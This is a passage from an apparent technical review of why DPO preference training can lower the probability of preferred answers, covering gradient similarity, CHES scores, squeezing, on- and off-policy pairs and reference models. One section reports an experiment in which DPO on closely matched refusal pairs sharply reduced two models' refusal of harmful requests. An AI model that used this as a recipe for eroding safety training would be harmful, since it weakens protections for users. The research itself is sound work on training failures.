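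$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-u)\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-u)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The chosen answer loses probability if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this is possible only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. Similarity alone is therefore not enough to lower the chosen answer's probability. If the two answers are identical, for example, their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect.

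In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found such pairs in UltraFeedback. In one, both answers are "Female." In another, the only differences are that one answer calls Dan "the protagonist" and includes an extra "a". On a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, they found that the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for 71.4% of the test pairs. The chosen answer's probability falls only under a stricter condition, so not all of these pairs necessarily cause displacement.

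Computing gradients for every pair is expensive, and Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients. If $H_w$ is (3, 0) and $H_l$ is (5, 1), the score is 15 − 9 = 6. If $H_l$ is (1, 4) instead, the score is 3 − 9 = −6. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation sets many coefficients to one, although only about 69% of them are positive in practice, so the score is an approximation that needs testing.

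### CHES against edit distance

An earlier proposal measured similarity from the text alone. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions separate the two answers. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem might differ in one digit. The words before the first difference have the same probability in both answers and cancel out of the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the rest. Pal and colleagues demonstrated the effect in controlled settings and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, as a remedy.

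Razin and colleagues compared the two measures on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They ran DPO on each subset separately and recorded the change in the chosen answers' log-probabilities. They repeated this with pairs ranked by edit distance and with pairs ranked by a simpler measure based only on the last hidden vector of each answer.

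On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly in every model. Chosen answers became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring subset and more likely after training on the lowest. The other two measures had no such relationship. Chosen answers gained probability in almost every subset they produced. This suggests that only a minority of the pairs caused the falls in these short runs.

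Edit distance probably fails because it measures differences in wording rather than meaning. Two refusals can share few words and still produce similar hidden vectors, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

CHES may work partly because it reflects the answers' lengths. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors from the two answers in a pair are positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues didn't test how well the difference in length predicts by itself. For their later filtering experiment, they divided the sums by the answers' lengths to remove this bias.

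### Interference between pairs

Training on other pairs in the dataset can also make a chosen answer less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole batch. After the single-pair step, the chosen answer and an answer similar in meaning to it became more likely, and the rejected answer became less likely. After the batch step, many of the chosen answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to correlations in meaning between answers from different pairs.

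Kim and colleagues measured only one step, so their result need not conflict with the falls in the chosen answer's probability that Razin and colleagues observed when training on a single prompt. In the No and Never example, a small first step also raises the chosen answer's probability.

Razin and colleagues analysed how preference pairs interfere with each other when answers are one token long. Training on a second pair lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen answer if the second pair marks that answer as rejected. It can also do so when the second pair contains two other answers, if the model already gives the chosen one a higher probability than the rejected one for the first prompt. Training then shifts probability for the first prompt towards the second pair's chosen answer. Removing pairs with similar answers would not prevent this kind of displacement.

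### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on two already tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 435 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and set aside 15% for testing. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, the ranking model PairRM chose the preferred answer. This is the on-policy recipe of the original DPO paper, and its only purpose here was to increase refusals.

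One pass of DPO over these pairs had the opposite effect:

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in the chosen answers' log-probability | −59.2 | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training requests, and the drops on the test requests were similar. Unlike in fine-tuning on benign data, no competing goal explains the loss here.

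Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the preference pairs. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals. One request asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's answers declined in one sentence and then offered other help in identical words. After DPO, the model wrote the email. In such a pair, the two refusals correspond to No and Never in the worked example, and compliance corresponds to Yes.

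Another result from Razin and colleagues complicates this comparison. When they trained each model only on pairs of refusals, and then only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases. If similar answers simply lost probability to their opposites, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made the models refuse more. The theory doesn't strictly require this, because it ties gains in probability to the geometry of the hidden vectors, not to opposite meanings. Still, the result suggests that refusal is fragile and that training on closely matched pairs can weaken it in more than one way.

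The training settings were also aggressive. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both models. This is five times both the rate in the original DPO experiments and the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried. With about 370 training pairs and batches of 32, the damage took only about twelve updates. The paper gives no refusal rates for lower learning rates, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would happen with ordinary settings.

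### Why tuned models are exposed

When a model that already behaves well writes both answers in each preference pair, few pairs contain a useful contrast. If it refuses half of all harmful requests and its two answers are independent, half of its pairs for those requests contain one refusal and one non-refusal. That share falls to 32% at a refusal rate of 80%, and to less than 10% at a rate of 95%. Mixed pairs are even rarer in practice, because some requests almost always draw a refusal and so the two answers aren't independent.

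In the remaining pairs, the judge picks a winner between two answers of the same kind, perhaps because one is slightly more polite. All pairs start with the same weight, so a trivial preference between two good refusals initially counts as much as a correction of a harmful answer. As a model improves, more of its training pairs become trivial in this way. Razin and colleagues note that repeated rounds of preference training create the same situation.

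A model's own answers are not always the riskier choice. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiment, the model's own rejected answers lowered the chosen answers' probability the least. They also had the smallest gradients, which fits the condition that a chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is larger. But the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, so the pairs were less closely matched than two samples from one model would be.

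### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

If near-identical pairs cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores and trained again at the same learning rate. They compared this with keeping all the pairs but adding an SFT term to the loss, and with replacing the pairs with "gold" ones, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that other models had written and people had labelled.

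| Training | Chosen answers, Gemma | Chosen answers, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no fall |

The two middle columns give the average change in log-probability. Filtering improved refusals more than adding the SFT term did, even though the chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability with filtering and gained probability with the SFT term. Filtering therefore seems to have changed where the probability went more than how much of it moved, and the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. This weakens the case for judging a run only by the probabilities of its chosen answers.

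The CHES ranking mostly separated mixed pairs, which have one refusal and one non-refusal, from pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to score higher. A developer could perhaps get the same benefit without hidden vectors by using the judge's labels to keep only the mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues don't report testing this.

The filtered set was also only 5% of the training data, or about 18 pairs. That is less than one batch, so one pass makes a single update instead of about twelve. Less training may explain some of the benefit, but not all of it, because refusals rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. The gold run is also hard to compare because its learning rate was five times lower.

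Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering throws away useful information along with the harmful pairs. They train on the clearer pairs in the usual way. For the difficult pairs, they make small random changes to the weights, check whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. Their method improved on existing ones in several model families, including Gemma 2 and Qwen3. However, they identify difficult pairs by the model's probabilities, not by CHES, so their results don't show that the pairs Razin and colleagues removed would have been useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method introduces pairs in a planned order, and on UltraFeedback it outperformed both DPO-Positive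 and DPO with an SFT term.

Similar pairs may even be preferable in some fields. *MCCE* (2025), which uses DPO to search for new molecules, reports that the loss oscillated severely when the two molecules in a pair had unrelated structures and fell smoothly when their structures were similar. Choosing the most dissimilar pairs can therefore make the loss less stable. This doesn't contradict the displacement results, which concern the probability of the chosen answers.

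### How much of the damage similarity explains

Razin and colleagues point out that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, and conclude that displacement may often be benign in that setting and need no remedy. An open-ended request usually has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them can easily move to another.

They suggest that mathematics is different because few answers to a problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. As evidence, they cite the benchmark losses that Meng and colleagues and others had reported. Their argument is plausible for the final number, but a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and probability could move from one wording to another without changing the result. They didn't test whether removing similar pairs prevents a drop on GSM8K.

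The difference between models is also hard to explain by similarity alone. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 lost mathematical ability and Gemma 2 did not, although both trained on pairs of their own answers. Gemma's pairs may have been less alike, or the probability may have moved to better answers, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

Im, Danieli and colleagues later found that much of the displacement occurs in a few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and measured how the log-probability of each token changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the most affected token in an answer typically lost about 10, so that one token can account for much of the fall in the whole answer's log-probability. They argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability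 of the chosen answers. Tokens that are already unlikely produce the largest gradients, which may be why the log-probabilities of a few of them change so much.

CHES sums the hidden vectors of a whole answer, so it can't show which tokens are responsible. Im and colleagues also note that the existing explanations, including similarity, come from work on particular losses, and that none satisfactorily explains displacement both in methods with a reference model and in methods without one.

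## Third explanation: the training answers are ones the model would not write

Preference pairs often contain answers from people or other models, and a tuned model may give such answers almost no probability. According to the third explanation, DPO damages the model by making these unlikely answers even less likely, which moves probability onto whatever the model was already most likely to write. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and offers it as a reason why DPO often works better with on-policy pairs.

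### How unlikely outside answers are

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, measured the difference on two models from the Chinese company Baichuan, with 13 and 33 billion parameters. They collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from three sources and recorded the average log-probability per token under each model before DPO:

| Source of the answers | 13B model | 33B model |
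|---|---|---|
| Better solutions sampled from the 33B model | −0.92 | −0.36 |
| Solutions supplied with the dataset | −1.68 | −1.43 |
| Solutions from a weaker Qwen model | −1.71 | −1.12 |

The 33B model gives a typical token a probability of about 70% in its own solutions and 24% in the dataset's. Over 100 tokens, the difference in log-probability adds up to 107.

An answer's probability under the model matters more than who wrote it. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, therefore counts an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. It also argues that the model learns nothing from answers far below the threshold, because their gradient vanishes. But every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of a run, so even very unlikely answers affect the first updates.

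### The squeezing effect

A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a prompt has several possible one-token answers with probabilities $p_i$, and training pushes down answer $y$ with a step of size $s$. If only the output vectors change, the logits become

$$z_i \;\leftarrow\; z_i + s\,p_i \quad (i\neq y),\qquad z_y \;\leftarrow\; z_y - s\,(1-p_y).$$

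The rejected answer's logit falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that answer's probability, so the likeliest answer gains most. With a step of size 5 and four possible answers, the results are:

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.007 |

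Pushing down D frees only 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.29, nearly all of it from B and C. If B was the chosen answer, it has lost two-thirds of its probability. The preference still looks better learned, because B is now about 19,000 times as likely as D, up from 30 times. Pushing down A instead, an answer the model would often write itself, moves most of the probability to B.

For a small step, the update rule shows which answers gain:

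$$\Delta\log p_i \approx s\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)\qquad (i\neq y)$$

In this example, the sum of squares is 0.46. When training pushes down D, an answer gains probability only if it starts above 0.45, and only A does. If 50 answers each have a probability of 0.02, the threshold is zero, so pushing one down raises all the others equally. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and the rejected answer has almost none, the threshold is at least 0.81, so every answer except the likely one loses probability. Tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so tuned models should be more prone to squeezing.

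Ren and Sutherland add that the effect gets stronger as the rejected answer gets less likely. In this example, the difference in likelihood between C and D matters little, since pushing down either one reduces B to 0.10. Whether the rejected answer is the model's favourite matters more. On-policy sampling makes the favourite more likely to be the rejected answer but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why a single prompt is not enough

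The example only pushes the rejected answer down, whereas DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If both pushes act on the same four probabilities, the terms in $p_i$ cancel, so B's logit rises by 5, D's falls by 5 and the others stay the same. B's final probability is 98%. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' proof for a fixed hidden vector.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two answers create different contexts. Two answers to a prompt share a context only until their first different token. From there on, each position in the rejected answer receives the downward push alone. To describe how such an update affects other contexts, they split its effect into three factors:

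$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the context that the model trains on, $x_o$ is another context and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the logits at $x_u$, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network links the two contexts, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. A large $\mathcal{K}$ lets squeezing in the rejected answer spread to the chosen answer and to unrelated ones. How much it spreads in a real network depends on the pushes from both the chosen and rejected answers, and Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between them to later work.

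### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and, separately, on 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the two answers and of many other texts, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both answers, answers to other questions and random sentences.

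Some of these texts gained probability during SFT, but almost all of them, including rephrasings of the chosen answer, lost it during DPO. The team then added up the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answers. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90.

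The result shows that the models came to assign much more probability to their top tokens, as the squeezing effect predicts. It doesn't show that those tokens were bad, since the most likely next token can be the one in the chosen answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that very peaked distributions could explain why some DPO-trained models repeat phrases.

A further experiment is closer to the situation of a tuned model. The team ran DPO after zero, one or ten passes of SFT. The longer the SFT, the faster the tracked answers lost probability during DPO. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to SFT making the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely. But a released Instruct model has had much more training than SFT on 5,000 examples, and most recipes use one pass of DPO rather than eight.

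Ren and Sutherland also tried training Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with one trained on the chosen answers alone. After both models had four passes of DPO on the same preference pairs, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Better pairs can't explain the gain, so this is the team's best evidence that it helps to start DPO with rejected answers that are already likely.

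### Damping the push on unlikely answers

*Gradient-Gated DPO* tests the idea more directly by weakening the downward push whenever the rejected answer is already unlikely. Its measure is $s$, the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens. A gate $g$ then scales the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss:

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

The rejected term keeps 99% of its strength when $s$ is 0.20, half at 0.10 and 8% at 0.05. A second version uses the least likely tokens in the answer instead of the mean. Gating also makes the margin grow more slowly, which keeps the pair's weight higher and thus prolongs the upward push on the chosen answer.

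On Pythia-410M and Anthropic's preference data, the log-probabilities changed as follows:

| Method | Widening of the gap | Change, chosen | Change, unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, both versions | 8.5 to 8.9 | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

The gate stopped the chosen answers from losing probability and greatly reduced the losses elsewhere. IPO achieved much of the same benefit without checking how likely the rejected answer was, so part of the gain may come from limiting the gap, as the first explanation would suggest. But a smaller gap alone does not protect the chosen answers. Ren and Sutherland's remedy also ended with a gap of about 9, and the chosen answers still lost as much probability as under ordinary DPO. The remedy did reduce the losses of unrelated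 answers, and Ren and Sutherland found that judged answer quality could still improve.

The gate also worked on other models of up to 7 billion parameters. All of them started from SFT checkpoints, and the published comparisons cover probabilities and judged answers, so they don't show whether the gate would protect a tuned model's mathematics or refusals.

Other papers trace the problem to different parts of the update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models for images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already treats as wrong. DPO's weight on these examples often doesn't shrink enough to stop the update from pushing their probability down further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that downward pushes grow fastest in directions where the loss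 curves sharply, and proposes a training method that avoids sharply curved regions.

### Evidence that the downward push is useful

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn against explaining a whole DPO run by the effect of one downward push. They saved a fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then went back through the checkpoints and calculated whether the upward and downward pushes at each one were moving the model towards or away from those answers.

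For prompts similar to the training data, the upward push on chosen answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. For a different set of prompts, the upward push accounted for most of this movement early in training, and the downward push on rejected answers accounted for most of it later. The pattern appeared in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. If squeezing had determined the final answers throughout, the downward push should have moved the model towards them from the start.

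Wang and colleagues then removed the downward push from early training, when it was working against the final answers. The win rate fell, so the push had been helping, perhaps by keeping the model from following the chosen answers too closely. A version that shifted gradually from upward to downward pushes scored higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. These models had also been through only SFT. The results suggest that a remedy should weaken the downward push selectively instead of removing it, though they don't rule out squeezing.

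### Many models with the same loss

Squeezing is one way that probability can shift to unwanted answers. The DPO loss does not prevent this, because it compares only the answers in the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that infinitely many models can minimise the same loss, including some that favour answers that appear in none of the pairs.

Their example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore have exactly the same loss, and the third answer's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 without changing it.

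The RLHF objective does distinguish between these models. If the reference probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the KL divergence is 0.1 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 2.2 for (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), so a KL penalty strongly favours the first unless the third answer has a high reward. According to Yan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues reached a similar but more general conclusion in a 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO: every model that is optimal for PPO is also optimal for DPO, but not the reverse.

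The example includes a contradiction only to give the DPO loss a finite minimum. With a single consistent pair, the models (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) also have equal losses, because the first answer is ten times as likely as the second in both. As with outcomes A and B earlier, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and the remaining probability goes to answers outside the pair. The solution a run reaches depends on the starting model, the network and the optimiser.

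Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small tree that imitates text generation. At each of three steps, a recurrent neural network chose one of three actions, so there were 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to reproduce three of the sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference pair, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the pair, often onto just a few of them. With DPO, the amount varied a lot between repeated runs, which is expected if many solutions fit equally well. But the network had just learned to imitate three sequences, including both in the pair, so the pair was on-policy in the loose sense. The experiment therefore shows that probability can move to unseen answers even without off-policy data.

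### On-policy and off-policy pairs compared

Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairs on their Baichuan models, which had already been through SFT. For the on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the dataset's own solution was the chosen answer and Qwen's was the rejected one. Two mixed versions took one answer from each source.

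Each cell in the table shows the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks, first on held-out problems from MATH, the training dataset, and then on SuperCLUE-Math, a separate test.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0 / 46.3 | 25.7 / 79.5 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 7.9 / 52.8 | 29.9 / 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan | 4.8 / 47.9 | 29.2 / 72.2 |
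| Baichuan | Qwen | 4.3 / 41.2 | 28.2 / 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 / 39.5 | 28.6 / 80.2 |

(The averages published for the 13B model appear to swap the weights of the two tests, so the separate scores are safer to compare.)

On-policy pairs gave or tied for the best result in every column. For the 13B model, fully off-policy pairs roughly halved the MATH score and lowered the SuperCLUE score by almost 7 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data weakens DPO. The 33B results don't support such a general claim, since fully off-policy pairs improved both of the 33B model's scores. Only the mixed pairs lowered a score for that model, and only on SuperCLUE.

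The size of the probability gap doesn't explain these differences either. The dataset's solutions were further from the 33B model's own than from those the 13B model trained on, yet the 33B model did better with them. The "on-policy" answers for the 13B model also came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues justify this by the models' similar training, but it means the smaller model learned from a stronger one. The sources also differed in quality and style, so the experiment can't show that probability alone caused the harm.

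The changes in probability also don't fit a simple squeezing account. In both models, the chosen answers lost probability only in the on-policy run, which gave the best scores. Yan and colleagues point instead to the rejected answers, which lost probability most slowly in that run. But among the other three runs of the 13B model, the run whose rejected answers fell least had the lowest scores. Its rejected answers fell by 0.12 per token, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 in the other two.

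Yan and colleagues' theory has a similar difficulty. They calculate that as the rejected answer's probability nears zero, the gradient with respect to that probability grows very large, while the chosen answer's gradient vanishes. This imbalance comes from measuring the gradient in probabilities. In log-probabilities, DPO's gradients for the two answers are equal in size, and their own token-level analysis finds gradients of similar size.

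The results of Cai and colleagues' programming experiment, which used a newer tuned model, are more favourable to on-policy data. The probability of the chosen answers fell least when the rejected answers were the model's own, though it still fell.

### Online DPO

On-policy pairs from the starting checkpoint become less typical of the model as training changes it. Online DPO avoids this by generating new pairs throughout the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure for each step:

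1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The developer updates the model with the DPO loss on these pairs, and the next step begins with new answers.

This brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, although the setup is still simpler than PPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that judging answers throughout training can add considerable overhead. A less demanding compromise is to generate one batch from the current model before starting or resuming DPO and mix it with existing off-policy pairs.

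Fresh samples also help with unseen answers. In the three-answer example, no pair includes the third answer, so nothing stops its probability from rising. Once it is likely, an online method will sample it, and the reward model can mark it as rejected. The DPO loss accepts answers from any source, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage. With a finite dataset, however, the source determines which answers the loss compares and which it leaves out.

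Online sampling works less well if the model already gives one answer almost every time. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, eight samples have an 85% chance of all being the third answer, which leaves nothing to compare. A tuned model can come close to this on prompts it answers very consistently, and its samples then form the closely matched pairs that are the problem in the second explanation.

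### Damage from the model's own answers

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that some of the worst damage to tuned models came from on-policy pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models whose refusal rates collapsed had written both answers in every pair. Training on the gold pairs from other models did not cause this collapse, but it used a lower learning rate.

Mathematics scores don't follow the predicted pattern either. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 Instruct trained on its own answers lost more on GSM8K than the freshly fine-tuned Llama 3 trained on other models' answers. Olmo 3's benchmark average also rose after training on pairs written entirely by other models.

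Squeezing could still have contributed to the losses with on-policy pairs. A sampled answer can contain a few unlikely tokens, and an answer that was likely at first becomes unlikely as DPO lowers its probability. In Yan and colleagues' small simulated model, on-policy answers took longer to reach very low probabilities because they started higher. This suggests that on-policy data delays squeezing, but a high learning rate or a long run could still cause it. One could test whether squeezing played a part in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment by repeating it with a gate on unlikely rejected answers and checking whether the refusals survive.

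## Fourth explanation: the tuned model is a poor reference point

DPO measures progress on each preference pair relative to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the tuned model. The fourth explanation is that this copy is a poor reference point. The training signal weakens before a pair that the tuned model ranks wrongly has been corrected, and when the model already ranks a pair correctly, training still unnecessarily widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Researchers have tried correcting the reference, updating it during training and replacing it with a stronger model. These changes often improved chat scores, but there is little evidence that they protect a tuned model's other skills.

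### Wrongly ranked and correctly ranked pairs

The gap $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. The reward margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The table shows the gradient weight for three pairs as $\Delta_\theta$ grows, with β = 0.1.

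| Reference model's gap | Weight at the start | Weight at a gap of 0 | Weight at a gap of 10 | Weight at a gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| +10 (right) | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In the first pair, the reference favours the rejected answer by 10. By the time the model is indifferent between the two answers, the margin is 1.0 and the weight has fallen to 0.27, so learning slows before the ranking is right. The reference already ranks the third pair correctly, but training still pushes its answers apart. When the model favours the chosen answer by 10 in both pairs, the third pair has four times the weight of the first.

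*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the early slowdown "premature satisfaction". Its strength depends on β and on how wrong the reference is. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 50 in log-probability, the weight on that pair at β = 0.1 has fallen to 0.007 by the time the model being trained rates both answers equally, so learning from it has almost stopped. At β = 0.01, the weight at the same point is 0.38.

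Premature satisfaction can explain why DPO leaves some of a tuned model's faults in place, but not why the model loses skills it already had. DPO's continued push on correctly ranked pairs is a more likely cause, because it widens margins without limit and shifts probability, as the earlier explanations describe.

### How often the reference disagrees with the labels

Yuan and colleagues calculated the reference gap for every training pair in UltraFeedback under three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, an SFT model and a model further trained with SimPO. The stronger versions favoured the rejected answer less often, but even the SimPO model did so in about 45% of pairs.

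This doesn't mean the model misjudges 45% of the pairs. The count uses the log-probabilities of whole answers, which fall with length, so the model may give a rejected answer a higher probability only because it is shorter. Even without that bias, the likelihood of an answer is a weak guide to its quality. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%.

The reference model sometimes disagrees with a label because the label is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that training harder on pairs where the two disagree could then amplify labelling errors. The risk is probably greater with a well-tuned model, because more of its disagreements with the labels will be due to such errors.

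### The assumption behind the equivalence with RLHF

Yang and colleagues base their condition for the equivalence of DPO and RLHF on an assumption: in every pair, the best model under RLHF must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This holds only if

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer, the model being trained can enter a region where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}<\Delta_\theta<0$. The DPO loss has improved, but the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues argue that the weakening gradient can trap models there.

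The RLHF optimum for such a pair lies in the same region or on its edge, so this alone doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF. To show a difference, the team proves that widening the gap beyond the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss further. But that is true of any pair whose label always favours the same response, including pairs that satisfy the assumption. The proof therefore demonstrates the unlimited margin described in the first explanation rather than a problem specific to poor references.

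On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption at β = 0.1. The average shift from the reward was 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that small means the chosen answer wins 50.5% of comparisons, which is implausibly low when the pair is the best and worst of several samples. The reward scores were probably on another scale. More realistic gaps would produce fewer violations, but many would remain because the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 47.

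### A loss that pushes harder

The team's remedy adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards larger gaps on the stored pairs, with a strength of γ. This leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The subtracted term keeps a pair's weight high for longer, and with γ = 0 the loss is ordinary DPO. Taken literally, the formula doesn't work for long answers. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁸, the subtracted term is about 10²⁷ at the team's setting of γ = 0.25, and the weight stays at 1 throughout training. Every pair would then have the same weight, as in the unweighted training that made a model repeat "when" in the original DPO experiments. The setting makes sense only if the experiments rescaled the probabilities,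 for example by averaging over tokens.

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, with these results:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.5 | 19.2 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 | 34.0 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Constrained loss | 26.6 | 32.6 | 35.1 |

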